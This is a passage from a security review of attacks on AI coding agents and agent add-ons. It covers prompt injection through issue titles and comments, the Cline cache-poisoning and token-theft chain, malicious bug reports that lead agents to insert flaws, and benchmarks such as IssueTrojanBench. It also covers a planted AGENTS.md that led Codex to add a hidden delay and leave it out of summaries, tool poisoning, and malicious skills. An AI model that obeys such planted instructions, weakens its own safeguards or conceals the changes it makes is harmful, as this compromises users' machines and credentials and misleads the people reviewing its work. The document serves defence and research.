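In *Adversarial Testing of Automated Program Repair Agents for Security Vulnerabilities*, Trad, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment with a stricter measure of success. They made five malicious versions of each of 150 real bug reports, 750 in total. Each version described the genuine bug but added a requirement that would introduce a flaw, such as weak protection of sensitive data or a way to run commands. An attack counted as successful only if the patch contained the working flaw and passed the project's tests.

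On average, 51.7% of the attacks succeeded across three models: 54.0% with MiniMax-M2.5, 52.5% with GPT-5-Mini and 48.5% with DeepSeek-R. The agents inserted the flaw in more than three quarters of cases, but about a third of those patches failed the tests. The agents repaired the genuine bug about as often as with the original reports. GPT-5-Mini repaired it more often with the malicious reports (63.5%) than with the originals (55.3%), possibly because the attackers' text was more specific about how to write the code.

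The 51.7% isn't directly comparable with the 90% in the earlier experiment, which didn't require patches to pass the tests. In that experiment, patches from 11 of the 38 security attacks failed the tests, so at most 27 attacks (71%) would have met the stricter standard.

Trad and colleagues kept only malicious reports that had already led another agent to insert the flaw, which raises the success rate. They also decided where the flaw should go by using each bug's correct patch, which an attacker reporting an unsolved bug wouldn't have. Many of the flaws are also hard to exploit from outside, because the inserted code reads a value from the machine's settings and an attacker would still need a way to change it.

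*Red Teaming Program Repair Agents* (2025) treated the attack as a search for the bug report that makes the patched program misbehave most while the patch still passes every test, and it tailored the text to one agent. When Trad and colleagues reran this method on 100 tasks, it succeeded in 18.8% to 26.4% of cases. The original method may do better, because they had to reconstruct four of its five types of report. The original release included only the patches for those four.

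Detection also looked poor, although average accuracy is a misleading measure of it. Four models classified reports as malicious or harmless with an average accuracy of 62.3%, even with guidance on what to look for. The published scores are consistent with a test set of all 750 malicious reports and the 150 originals, where labelling every report malicious would score 83%. If that was the test set, the best judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, caught about 60% of the malicious reports and wrongly flagged only about 2% of the originals. A project could use such a filter without annoying many honest reporters, but it would still miss about two in five attacks.

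Judges that saw the report, the patch and automatic code scan results did somewhat better, averaging 65.9% accuracy, with a best result of 75.8%. In 359 cases, a judge missed the attack because it mistook the harmful part for an ordinary repair or feature request, and in 161 because it was looking for an explicit sign of bad intent. Attacks that slow a program down were the hardest to detect in the bug reports, because the added work resembles normal input checking.

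### Proofs of concept that don't work

Defenders use proofs of concept to test whether a server is vulnerable and whether a patch has worked. Anyone can publish one on GitHub, and many are useless.

Most of the hundreds of purported exploits that Otto reported after PHP's October release were broken. Two days after the release, dozens of experts told Greig (2026), in *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow*, that no attack had succeeded and that most available exploits worked only in ideal laboratory conditions. Such an exploit is still evidence that the flaw is real, and someone may improve it. Information Age's *Hackers exploit critical PHP flaws in the wild* (2026) has since reported active exploitation, so the early failures were not a good reason to leave PHP unpatched.

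Greig's article doesn't say how many hours defenders spent sorting through the PHP exploits. At ten minutes each, 300 of them would take 50 hours, and every company that tracks exploits would have to repeat the work.

By mid-August 2026, VulnCheck's staff had reviewed more than 17,800 proofs of concept and write-ups that year, nearly 80 a day including weekends, compared with roughly 20,000 in all of 2025. They accepted about 45% of the exploits they reviewed on GitHub, down from about 51% in the previous couple of years. The most common reason for rejection was that the repository contained no exploit code, often just an AI-generated summary. Some rejected repositories contained only a program that checks for the flaw.

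Peterson describes how the team recognised a fake exploit for the libssh2 flaw, which involves an error in handling memory. A real exploit must send its data with a particular form of encryption, but this one used none. It also waited for the target to connect back, without the preparation needed to make the target do so. Noticing these faults takes some knowledge of the flaw, although Peterson says most AI-generated fakes are easier to spot.

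A broken proof of concept can mislead an agent. If an agent uses one to test its company's server, the attempt will fail even if the server is vulnerable, and the agent may report that the server is safe. Fake exploits can also distort priorities, because many commercial products count exploits on GitHub as a sign of risk without checking them.

A small share of the published code attacks the person who runs it. Someone copied VulnCheck's own scanner for a flaw in Juniper equipment, added a hidden step that downloaded and ran malware, and published the result on GitHub. An agent that runs such a scanner gives the attacker access to the defender's machine. GitHub has removed almost every repository that VulnCheck reported, usually within a week, but defenders are likely to want a scanner in the first few days after a disclosure.

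### Official advisories and CVE records

None of the cases above is a confirmed attack that used an official advisory or CVE record to carry instructions. The closest are the reports that led an agent to undo CVE fixes. They were based on published fixes, but the agent received them as ordinary bug reports in an experiment.

The demonstrations suggest that the agent would be a weak defence against such an attack. Agents ran a package because it was recommended in an error log, and they have better reason to trust an official advisory, where a planted upgrade step would also look normal.

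But these experiments don't show that an attacker could get the text published. Sentry accepts errors from anyone with the public credential, but the documentation test left out the maintainer's review. To change a CVE description, an attacker would have to deceive or break into the organisation responsible for it, and the catalogue's public change history would show the edit. Many people closely read new records of serious flaws, so an obvious command might not last long. A wrong version number could last longer because it looks like an honest mistake.

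Linked pages are easier to attack because, as in the hypothetical hospital case, their text can change without any edit to the official record.

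## Instructions planted in code repositories

On most public GitHub projects, a stranger can open an issue, comment on one or propose a code change (a pull request). Maintainers who can't keep up increasingly use an agent to read these as they arrive and label them, summarise long discussions or answer questions. The agent usually runs in GitHub Actions, a service for automated jobs that many projects also use to build and publish their releases.

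In February 2026, an attack on the coding tool Cline ended with developers installing an altered version of the tool. The attackers probably gained access through an agent of this kind.

### From an issue title to a release

Cline is an open-source coding agent with more than five million installs. On 21 December 2025, its maintainers set up a Claude agent to respond to new issues. *Clinejection* (Khan, 2026) describes how anyone could have used that agent to take over Cline's releases.

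The chain starts with the issue's title, which Cline's set-up copied straight into the agent's prompt. Khan wrote a title that looked like an error message and included an instruction to install a helper package before continuing. When he tested this in his own copy of the repository, Claude installed the package every time.

Installing a package can run a script that comes with it, and Claude had no chance to inspect this script. It saw the package's address, but the address looked like Cline's own because GitHub lets a project's address refer to code in an outsider's copy of the project.

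The attacker could now run programs inside the triage job, but the job had little worth stealing. Cline had restricted its GitHub token, and the only other secret directly exposed was a key for Anthropic's models.

An attacker who controlled the triage job could reach Cline's nightly release job through a cache, a store of downloaded files that saves jobs from fetching them again. All jobs on a project's main branch share one cache, and the release job took its third-party packages from it. The triage job couldn't overwrite or delete existing entries. But since November 2025, GitHub has removed the least recently used entries as soon as a cache exceeds 10 GB, whereas it previously did so once a day. An attacker could fill the cache with junk, let GitHub remove the genuine packages, and store altered ones under the same names, all within minutes.

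At about 2 a.m. UTC, the nightly job, which held Cline's publishing credentials, would load the altered packages and run the attacker's code. Those credentials were meant for test releases, but they could also publish ordinary ones, because the two marketplaces for Cline's editor extension tie a credential to the publisher, and Cline used one package for both kinds of release on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages.

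The planted instructions led Claude to install the helper package, which ran the attacker's code. The shared cache then carried that code from the triage job, which had almost no privileges, into the release job, which could publish to every user. This turned the hijacking of a triage agent into a supply-chain attack. If the release job had downloaded fresh packages, Cline would have lost little more than an API key, even with an agent that was just as easy to trick and had the same shell access.

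### The token that Cline didn't revoke

Khan reported the problem privately on 1 January and tried four more times to reach someone, including a direct message to Cline's chief executive. He published his findings after 39 days. Cline removed the triage agent within 30 minutes, according to grith's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines*, and later told Khan that its response time had been unacceptable.

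Someone else had probably got in already. Between 31 January and 3 February, Cline's nightly jobs failed in an unusual way that matches the use of a public cache-poisoning tool Khan had written. The day after Khan published, an anonymous person emailed him and claimed to hold working credentials for npm and one of the marketplaces. Khan told Cline, which replied that it had revoked everything.

Cline had deleted the wrong npm token, and on 17 February someone used the surviving one to publish version 2.3.0 of its command-line tool, with an added step that installed OpenClaw, another AI agent. Cline stopped recommending that version about eight hours later. An audit that Cline had finished a few days earlier found no unauthorised releases of its extension, which accounts for most of Cline's reach. grith's figure of 4,000 machines is probably a count of downloads, which can include build servers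 and repeat installations.

Cline considers OpenClaw harmless, and the rest of the tool was unchanged. But the attacker could just as easily have installed something that steals passwords. The damage was small because of what the attacker chose to install, so it is a poor measure of how serious the weakness was.

It isn't certain that an issue title started the attack. SafeDep's *AI Agent Cline v2.3.0 Compromised* says nobody has publicly confirmed how the attacker stole the token, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1680* says only that the attacker "reportedly" used the triage agent. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) says the attacker exploited the same flaw eight days after Khan's disclosure. But Cline had removed the triage agent by then, so the theft must have happened earlier, and the attacker needed only the leftover token on the 17th.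 Khan considers the triage agent the most obvious route, and no other has come to light.

According to grith, the attacker found the demonstration in Khan's test repository and used it against Cline. If that is right, the attacker had a tested attack before the public was warned, and Cline's silence gave them weeks to use it.

### PromptPwnd and Comment and Control

Cline's maintainers set up their agent about two weeks after a public warning against one of its settings. The warning came from the security company Aikido, and BeyondMachines' *PromptPwnd* (2025) relayed it on 6 December. Aikido had found that some agents in automated jobs on GitHub and GitLab read strangers' text while holding valuable credentials.

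By default, Anthropic's GitHub agent runs only when someone with write permission to the repository triggers it. Cline had turned this restriction off. Daelman's *PromptPwnd* calls turning it off extremely dangerous. In Aikido's tests, an attacker who could trigger a job with the restriction off could almost always make it leak a privileged GitHub token, even if the job left the attacker's text out of the prompt and Claude looked it up itself.

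Aikido's main demonstration used the triage agent from Google's Gemini CLI project. This agent was much more restricted than Cline's and could only print text and view, edit or comment on issues. Aikido wrote an issue with planted instructions that looked like an addition to the agent's instruction file. The agent then edited the issue to include its credentials, where anyone could have read them. The short list of permitted commands didn't prevent this because one of them could publish text.

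The demonstration used a private copy and test credentials, and Google fixed the problem within four days. Daelman says that at least five Fortune 500 companies are affected, but that only some of the jobs have a confirmed way in and outsiders can't trigger some of them.

The next disclosure, in April 2026, covered three products. According to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, the security engineer Aonan Guan worked on it with researchers from Johns Hopkins University. He called the method "Comment and Control", a play on the command-and-control servers that attackers normally use to direct malware. In this method, the attacker uses GitHub instead, placing instructions in a pull request title, an issue or a comment, and can receive stolen data the same way. In the Gemini case, the agent posted its full API key as a public comment.

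GitHub's Copilot agent was the hardest of the three to attack. Guan's article, reposted on ThreatCluster, describes three protections that GitHub had added around the model: filtering of the agent's environment, scanning for secrets and a network firewall. Guan writes that he bypassed all of them.

According to BestHub's *Prompt Injection Threat*, Guan reported the Claude problem on 17 October 2025 and the Gemini problem twelve days later. He had therefore found the pattern well before Aikido published, although Aikido describes itself as the first to identify and disclose it. Anthropic had released a fix by late November and GitHub by early March. The three companies paid him a total of $1,937. OffSeq's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* reports no known real attacks that used the method.

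PromptPwnd and Comment and Control were demonstrations, while the Cline case involved an actual attacker. The researchers could see exactly what each agent did in the demonstrations, which makes them better evidence about the agents. The Cline case is more informative about the consequences because someone did publish the package.

### A stranger who looks like the maintainer

A cautious developer might tell an agent to take advice only from the project's maintainers. GitHub records who wrote each comment, and the tool that fetches an issue passes those names to the agent.

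*Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) describes an attack on agents that read GitHub comments through a tool. The tool returns the comments as a list in a fixed format, with markers between them. An attacker posts a single comment that imitates those markers, followed by a maintainer's name and advice that includes a command. GitHub correctly stores this as one comment by a stranger, and the tool's output is accurate, but the model reads it as two comments and attributes the second to the maintainer. When the developer asks for the maintainer's fix, the agent runs the attacker's command.

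The researchers confirmed the attack in Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. The weakness is the same one Ye and colleagues found in role markers.

### IssueTrojanBench

Khan's title worked every time he tried it, but he tested only one title on one agent. In *IssueTrojanBench*, Singh, Yang and Chen (2026) measured more generally how often coding agents carry out harmful instructions in issues. They turned six genuine issues from two Python projects, SymPy and requests, into 696 malicious variants. The variants differed in the harmful action, the format that carried it, and superficial features such as capitalisation or translation into French.

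Each variant went to six combinations of agent and model, which makes 4,176 runs. The agents carried out the unsafe action in 2,776 of them, or 66.5%, as Promptfoo's *Malicious GitHub Issue Injection Against Coding Agents* reports. Vaughan (2026), in *IssueTrojanBench*, a commentary on the paper, breaks the result down by type of action:

| Unsafe action | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Installing a disguised package | 96.6% |
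| Changing the agent's own configuration to weaken its safeguards | 84.7% |
| Creating a hidden script for repeated use | 59.8% |
| Overloading the machine with parallel tasks | 24.9% |

The agents seem to have judged actions by how harmful they looked. Many real fixes involve installing a package, so that request hardly stood out, whereas few genuine issues ask for thousands of simultaneous tasks. The overall 66.5% is a simple average of the four rates, so it depends on which actions the researchers chose. A benchmark with more package installations would have produced a higher figure for the same agents.

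Planted instructions succeeded 72.2% of the time whether they were in an issue, a comment, a PDF, a web page or a source-code comment, but only 16.7% of the time in an image's alternative text. Vaughan suggests that image processing may lose or remove this text before the model reads it, in which case the lower rate doesn't mean that agents are less likely to follow instructions attached to images.

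Five of the rates were identical and the superficial changes made no difference, so many of the 4,176 runs were near-repetitions of one another, which is a reason for caution about the sample. Promptfoo points out that all the runs came from six issues in two repositories, with a single wording for the developer's request. The results are evidence of large differences between actions, but they don't provide a reliable rate for issues in general.

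The results also can't be used to rank the products, because the differences between them may come entirely from the models they ran. Codex Desktop carried out 79.2% of the requests, Cursor 66.5% and Claude Code 41.1%. By model, the rates were 84.8% for GPT-5.3 Codex, 73.6% for GPT-5.4 and 41.1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Vaughan has published two versions of which agent ran which model, and neither fits these averages. The averages do fit if Codex Desktop ran the two GPT models, Cursor ran all three models and Claude Code ran only Sonnet. In that case, Sonnet's rate was 41.1% in both Cursor and Claude Code, and the two GPT models together averaged 79.2% in both Cursor and Codex Desktop.

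Vaughan cites a contrasting experiment by Bagmar and Saraf on malicious set-up instructions, in which the same model caught an attack in one harness but installed the package in another. The harness may matter more for some attacks than for others.

Of the 1,400 runs in which the agent resisted, the model openly refused in 1,160 and treated the source of the text as untrustworthy in the other 240. The software around the model blocked none of the attacks. The agents worked autonomously, with nobody to turn down suspicious requests, so the results don't show how much confirmation prompts would have helped. Putting markers around the outside text offered little protection.

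The 240 runs are less than 6% of the total. Models that stopped mostly did so because of the action itself, and seldom because a stranger had asked for it. A stranger therefore has a good chance of getting a model to do something that looks normal, as the fake Sentry errors also showed.

### Ordinary set-up steps

The second most successful action in IssueTrojanBench was changing the agent's configuration. Such a change can remain after the issue that caused it is gone, as can the false dependency that Opus wrote into instruction files in Shmueli's test. *GitInject* (2026), which tests agents in automated build jobs, describes injection through configuration files as more dangerous than injection through text in a pull request.

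An attacker who controls the repository itself does not need any suspicious text. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026), published for 0DIN, Mozilla's AI security programme, describes such a case. A developer downloads a project and asks Claude Code to get it running. The set-up notes call for a Python package, which stops with an error because it has not been initialised. The error message gives the command to initialise it, and Claude Code runs that command.

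The command starts a script that looks up a value in the DNS, the internet's directory of domain names, and runs whatever it finds. In the demonstration, the value opened a connection that let the researchers control the machine with the developer's permissions. The attacker can change the value at any time without editing the repository.

SecurityWeek reports that the repository contains no malicious instructions or code. This is true of the final payload, which is never in the project, so neither a scanner nor a reviewer can find it there. But the attack works only if a script that executes an unknown value from the internet is already on the machine, and a careful reviewer would object to that script whatever the value was. According to the researchers, Claude Code evaluated the error message and never saw what the script fetched.

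A person who followed the notes by hand would also have infected the machine. The agent makes infection more likely because it handles the error on its own, so the developer may not learn that anything went wrong during set-up. OECD's *AI Coding Assistant Claude Code Exploited via Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) misleadingly attributes the attack to hidden prompts. The only instruction was a visible error message with a suggested remedy, and legitimate software routinely produces such messages. The entry does make clear that the attack was a demonstration.

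An agent may be vulnerable even when it is checking code for security problems. AI Now Institute's *Exploit Brief* describes an attack on agents doing this with someone else's library. Text spread through the library's source code was enough to make Claude Code in its "auto-mode", or Codex with "auto-review", act against the user who requested the check. The attack didn't need a configuration file, a skill or an MCP server.

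Placing such text well takes some knowledge of the project, but this can be automated. The system in *Trojan Horse* (2026) selects where to put the payload in a copy of a real open-source project. The benchmark built with it gives the agent a normal task, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, that never mentions the payload. This is closer to daily work than a test in which the developer points the agent to the malicious text.

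### A dependency that writes AGENTS.md

The attacker doesn't have to own the repository, because most projects run code from other people's libraries. NVIDIA's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* shows how a compromised library can take over the agent that works on the project.

The test project was a small program that prints a greeting, and the developer asked Codex to change the greeting. NVIDIA's researchers had written a library for the program that checked whether it was running in Codex's environment. If it was, the library wrote an AGENTS.md file with instructions for the agent to ignore the developer's request, add a five-minute delay to the program, and leave the delay out of its descriptions of the change. Codex added the delay and used a code comment to ask other AI tools not to mention the delay when they summarised the code. The agent had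 no internet access, but the library was already inside the environment.

According to the summary on NVIDIA's page, OpenAI replied that the attack doesn't add significant risk beyond that of any compromised dependency. NVIDIA partly agrees, since the attacker must already be able to run code.

OpenAI's reply is right for a library that ships with the finished product. Such a library can delay the program, or do something much worse, on every customer's machine, so writing to AGENTS.md first would be an unnecessary step. The reply is also right that malicious code in the build environment could edit the project's source files directly.

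The reply is less convincing for a library that developers use only to build or test the product. The library's code never reaches customers, but a change the agent makes to the product does, and it stays there after the developers remove the library. The change also arrives as the requested work, under a description the attacker has influenced, so it looks much less strange than an unexplained edit by a test library would.

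NVIDIA's version would have been fairly easy to catch. The planted file told Codex to do nothing except add the delay, so the greeting would have stayed the same and the developer would have had reason to open the code. A real attacker would do better to let the agent complete the developer's task too.

### Altered settings at cryptocurrency firms

Intruders have since used agent configuration in real attacks. In the November report that described exploit_agent, Google Threat Intelligence Group also described several break-ins at cryptocurrency companies in North America and Europe and attributed them to a suspected North Korean group.

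KIberblick's *Backdoor über die Claude-Code-Konfiguration* (2026) describes how the group created fake recruiter profiles with AI-generated photographs and invited its targets to online meetings. The meeting page displayed a message about a supposed technical problem, with instructions to run a diagnostic script that gave the group access. The group then entered the company's internal repositories and changed the project settings for Claude Code so that starting the agent downloaded a backdoor. To attract less attention, it gave its GitHub access tokens names that suggested Microsoft Copilot.

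These settings are instructions to the harness, which acts on the file before the model has read anything. A developer could therefore download the backdoor even when running a model that resists every injection in IssueTrojanBench.

An argument like OpenAI's applies here too. The intruders could already write to internal repositories, so they could have hidden the same download in a build script. But the settings file had practical advantages. The infection could spread from one employee to every colleague who opened the project in Claude Code, and the download ran on the developers' own computers, which often hold credentials for other systems. People may also review a build script more carefully than an agent's settings, at least until they hear of attacks like this one. Vaughan recommends that projects treat AGENTS.md as code, with a review before every change, and this makes sense for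 settings files too.

A review would stop an outsider's pull request more reliably than a change from an intruder with a maintainer's account, who may be able to approve the change or turn the review off.

### Whether a human merge is enough

Pillar Security demonstrated an attack involving one agent that delegates work to another. Google replied that a human still merges the code.

This is a good answer when the agent can cause harm only through the code it proposes and the person who merges it reads the actual change. In NVIDIA's test, the delay was one visible line at the start of a very short program. A maintainer who looked at the code would have found it, even if the summary didn't mention it.

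Many of the other attacks succeed without a merge. The Gemini CLI agent published its credentials by editing an issue. In 0DIN's demonstration, the attacker gained control of the machine while the agent was still setting up the project. Installing a disguised package, the most successful action in IssueTrojanBench, can run the attacker's script immediately, so the script may already have run by the time a maintainer rejects the resulting pull request.

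Cline relied on a similar safeguard. In its first reply to Khan, the company said that production releases required a maintainer's approval, which had reduced the exposure. But the approval was a step in Cline's own release process. The stolen token worked directly with npm, so whoever published version 2.3.0 didn't need that approval.

If an attack requires a merge, the protection that review offers depends on how much time the reviewer has. When overloaded maintainers rely on an agent's summary to decide which changes to examine closely, an attacker who controls the summary can influence that choice. Delegation between agents may make this worse, because the second agent receives its task from the first and the maintainer may see only a request from a trusted tool.

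## Agent skills, MCP servers and what provenance can prove

In most of the repository attacks, the agent came across the attacker's text while working on something else. Agent skills and MCP servers, by contrast, are add-ons that people install on purpose to give an agent new abilities. Provenance checks can establish who published an add-on and whether it has changed since. But in the two best-documented attacks through add-ons, nobody tampered with a file after its author published it.

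### Text that works before any code runs

A skill is usually a folder with a file named SKILL.md, which explains in ordinary language how to do a task. The folder may also contain scripts. Typically the model first sees only the name and a short description of each installed skill, and opens the full file when it seems relevant to a task. The file's text then enters the context alongside the user's request.

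An agent has to follow the instructions in SKILL.md for the skill to be useful, so a rule against obeying external content can't apply to them. If one of those instructions is to install a helper program, the agent may do so before any script in the skill's folder has run, and a scanner that examines only the scripts would miss it.

Text from an MCP server reaches the model even earlier. When an agent connects to a server, it requests a list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and input format. All of this goes into the prompt, so a description can influence the model even if the model never calls the tool. *MCPGuard* (2025) gives the example of a description with a "global rule" that the agent must run this tool before any other. Researchers call this kind of attack tool poisoning.

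An attacker may be able to mislead an agent without planting a command, by offering a tool that resembles a legitimate one. MCP requires tool names to be unique within one server but not across servers. In *When Tool Names Are Not Identities*, Anbiaee, Dadkhah and Ghorbani (2026) connected five models to a legitimate server and an attacker's server, and varied the name, description and input format of the attacker's tool. The models went wrong most often when all three fitted the task and the name was an exact copy. GPT-5.4, Qwen3.7 Max and DeepSeek V3 often picked the attacker's tool. Claude Sonnet 5 more often asked the user to clarify. This is safer, but the user may not know which of two tools with the same name is genuine either.

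Skills are harder to monitor than tools. Help Net Security's *One in four MCP servers opens AI agent security to code execution* (2026) cites Noma Security's point that defenders can log what an agent sends to an MCP tool and what comes back, while the effect of a skill depends on the rest of the conversation. But these logs don't show what the server does with the data before it responds.

### One added line in postmark-mcp

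Companies use Postmark to send emails from their software. Postmark's owner maintains an official MCP server on GitHub that lets agents send emails through the service. According to the security firm Koi, a developer copied the server's code and published it on npm as postmark-mcp.

Koi counts fifteen clean versions of the postmark-mcp package. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* dates the altered version, 1.0.16, to 17 September 2025. That version had one extra line of code, which sent a blind copy of every email to an address the developer controlled. Postmark says it had nothing to do with the package and had not published an MCP server on npm before the incident.

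This attack used no planted instructions, so a model that resists every prompt injection would have leaked the same emails. The agent called the tool to send an email, the tool sent it, and the agent received confirmation.

The scale of the theft is uncertain. Koi estimates that 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day, but calls this a guess. It assumes that a fifth of 1,500 weekly downloads were in use, which gives 300 organisations. ThaiCERT counts just over 1,643 downloads before the package disappeared from npm, barely more than one week's worth at Koi's rate. Downloads probably overstate the number of users, as with Cline's altered release, so 300 organisations is likely too many.

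Snyk's *Malicious Package Affecting postmark-mcp package, versions >=1.0.16* (2025) dates the public disclosure to 26 September, nine days after the release. Koi contacted the developer, who didn't reply but deleted the package from npm. This stopped new installations, but installed copies continued to forward emails.

### Counting the malicious skills on ClawHub

OpenClaw is an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer, often with access to email, calendars and chat. Its users get skills from a marketplace called ClawHub. In early 2026, anyone with a GitHub account more than a week old could publish there.

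In late January, attackers began uploading skills disguised as cryptocurrency trackers, video tools and updaters. The documentation was long and looked professional, but its prerequisites section included instructions to install a helper program, which was malware that stole passwords, cryptocurrency wallets and access keys.

The reader of a malicious skill's instructions could be a person or an agent. Antiy CERT's *ClawHavoc* describes users who were tricked into copying the commands themselves. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, reports that 91% of the malicious skills also used prompt injection to make the agent help with the attack. That figure covers only malicious skills, so it doesn't show how common prompt injection was across ClawHub.

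Published counts of malicious OpenClaw skills range from more than 230, in ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover Over 200 Malicious Skills on OpenClaw Distributing Password-Stealing Malware* (2026), to Antiy CERT's 1,184. Koi (2026) published two counts, and OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) gives another.

| Source | Date in 2026 | What it covered | Malicious skills |
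|---|---|---|---|
| ThaiCERT | 27 January to 1 February | Skills found on ClawHub and GitHub | More than 230 |
| Koi | 1 February | All 2,857 skills then on ClawHub | 341 |
| OpenSourceMalware | 3 February | Skills from seven accounts | 386 |
| Antiy CERT | 5 February | Every skill in ClawHub's history, including removed ones | 1,184 |
| Koi | 16 February | More than 10,700 skills | 824 |

Antiy CERT's count of 1,184 and Koi's later count of 824 don't form a single series. Antiy CERT included skills that ClawHub had already removed, while Koi's first audit covered what was on the marketplace at the time. Koi's two counts are easier to compare. The number of malicious skills more than doubled in about two weeks, but their share fell from 11.9% to at most 7.7% because ClawHub grew even faster.

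OpenSourceMalware's figure of 386 skills is slightly unclear. Its text attributes them all to a second wave that began on 31 January, but its table divides them among accounts from both waves. The count also seems to include at least one skill that its own list marks as not malicious.

All the counts depend heavily on a few prolific accounts. Two of the twelve accounts in Antiy CERT's list published 1,067 of the 1,184 skills (90%). One of them uploaded 28 copies of the same fake updater under names with different endings. *MalSkillBench* (2026) examined 703 malicious skills from ClawHub and also found a few large campaigns, mostly familiar supply-chain abuse in a new format. None of the counts measures how many people or agents followed the instructions.

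Snyk (2026) audited a similar number of skills but found far fewer malicious ones. It reported at least one security flaw in 36.82% of them and a critical flaw in 13.4%. According to Obot's *The New Supply Chain Frontier*, human reviewers confirmed a malicious payload in 76 of the 3,984 skills audited, about 1.9%. Snyk's headline gives the number as "1467 Malicious Payloads", but that is the number of skills with any security flaw.

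### Ox Security's figures

In a larger study published later in the year, the security company Ox Security analysed 542,207 open-source components between July and October 2026, across npm, PyPI (the Python registry), MCP servers and agent skills. Ox sells supply-chain security, so it gains if readers consider these components dangerous.

According to Infosecurity Magazine, 22% of the MCP servers that Ox flagged contained prompt injection or tool poisoning, and 16% ran code during installation or import. For flagged skills, the figures were 26% and 0%. The 0% is probably largely due to the format, since installing a skill usually means copying files for the agent to read later. Ox also found instructions to send data out in 44% of skills, presumably meaning flagged skills.

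The article doesn't give the number of MCP servers or skills Ox flagged, so readers can't convert these percentages into shares of all servers or skills. If Ox flagged one server in a hundred, for example, 22% of flagged servers would be about one server in 450.

Three other figures bear directly on provenance:

- Ox found a source owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages.
- 67% of servers ran on infrastructure that the publisher controls, where outsiders can't verify which code is running.
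- 82% were malicious in the first version Ox observed.

The article doesn't state whether these are shares of all servers or only of flagged ones. The 82% almost certainly describes flagged or malicious servers, because otherwise four in five MCP servers would be malicious. The other two shares could describe either all servers or only flagged ones. Ox may also have missed clean versions that a publisher deleted before the study began.

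### Hashes and pinned versions

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. Changing one character of the file gives a different hash, and finding another file with the same hash is practically impossible. A match proves that a file is identical to the one somebody hashed earlier, but not that the earlier file was safe.

Pinning restricts an installer to one version of a package, ideally identified by its hash, until someone changes the setting. This could have stopped the attack on Cline, because the release job would have detected the swap if it had compared its cached packages with recorded hashes.

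A user who pinned postmark-mcp to 1.0.15 would not have received 1.0.16 automatically. But most users eventually update, and then they have to read the new code or hope that somebody else has. Waiting two weeks before updating would have been enough here, since the disclosure came after nine days. One day would have been enough to avoid the poisoned March 2026 release of LiteLLM, a component of many agent frameworks. That release stayed online for three hours and had nearly 47,000 downloads, according to Help Net Security's *Prompt injection still drives most agentic AI security failures in production*.

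However, applying the two-week rule to security fixes would leave known flaws open for two weeks, and the PaperCut attacker needed only four days. Exempting security fixes is sensible, but an attacker can describe a malicious release as a security fix.

Pinning would not have protected users from a ClawHub skill that was malicious from the start, because they would have kept the same malicious version and its hash would have matched every time. If Ox's 82% figure is right, most malicious MCP servers are also malicious from the start, and change detection helps only with the remaining 18%.

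A hash can reveal changes only in the content it covers. *MCP-38* (2026) notes that MCP clients do not alert users when a tool's definition changes. *MCP-DPT* (2026) describes a scanner, MCP-Scan, that can pin trusted tools and inspect their descriptions. But postmark-mcp's extra line was in the code, and Koi found no other change, so a hash of the description alone would still have matched. When a server runs on the publisher's own infrastructure, the user never receives the code and can hash little besides the description.

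Some skills also fetch part of their content each time they run. Unit 42 found a financial-advice skill on ClawHub that downloaded a list of products from its publisher's website before answering any question. It then recommended those products through links that earned the publisher a commission. The publisher could change the recommendations without altering the skill, so a pinned hash would still have matched.

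### Signatures and build attestations

A valid digital signature proves that someone with access to the private key signed exactly these bytes. It doesn't prove that the key's rightful owner signed them, since a thief's signature would look the same. Nor does it prove that the software is harmless. *Signed, Sealed, Leaked* (Aun, Alhartomi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this with a text-recognition tool that contains a hidden routine for leaking data. The tool's signature is valid because it covers the hidden routine along with everything else.

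Checking signatures would not have exposed the altered version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp, because the person who published the clean versions apparently published that one too and could have signed them all with the same key.

A stricter check that accepted only packages signed by Postmark could have helped, though, because it would have rejected every version, including the harmless ones. Users would still have had to decide whose signature to expect, and someone who searched npm by name might have assumed that the developer was Postmark.

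ClawHub didn't require publishers to sign anything, according to Obot. *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026) adds that no marketplace tied a publication to a verified identity, so the twelve accounts looked like any other new accounts. Verified identities would have made it harder for banned publishers to return, but they don't rule out a malicious publisher. Koi says the postmark-mcp developer used a real name and had a GitHub profile full of legitimate projects.

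Sigstore makes signing easier and leaves the publisher with no long-lived key for a thief to steal. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one on GitHub, and receives a short-lived certificate. A public log then records the signature. A successful check proves that someone with control of that account signed the file.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) is a framework for recording how a file was produced. The record is called an attestation, and according to *Human-Certified Module Repositories for the AI Age* (2026), it can include the build service, the build instructions and the hashes of the dependencies. If the attestation is valid and the build service is trustworthy, the file came from the recorded build. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that neither Sigstore nor SLSA records which registry delivered the file to the user.

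A user who required a build attestation from Cline's own release job would have rejected version 2.3.0, because that job never produced it. But if the attacker had sent the malicious release through the nightly job with its poisoned cache, Cline's build service could have issued a valid attestation for it.

An attestation could have linked version 1.0.16 of postmark-mcp to source code that contained the extra line. This would have made the change easier to trace, but someone would still have had to notice it. Most of the ClawHub skills were mainly text, with little or nothing to build, so an attestation would have added almost nothing to a signature.

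### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials lists the components in a product. A successful check proves that the product's contents match the list. If the supplier has signed the list, the check also shows who declared it.

The component lists for the last clean version of postmark-mcp and for 1.0.16 would probably have been identical, because the developer added a line of code and no new component. An inventory becomes useful after the disclosure, when a company has to find every machine with the bad version. Deleting the package from npm didn't remove it from computers that already had it, and Koi says MCP servers often don't appear in companies' inventories.

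An accurate list of the ClawHub skills' contents could have left out the malware, because the skills contained only instructions for getting the helper program, which came later from another website.

### Registry vetting

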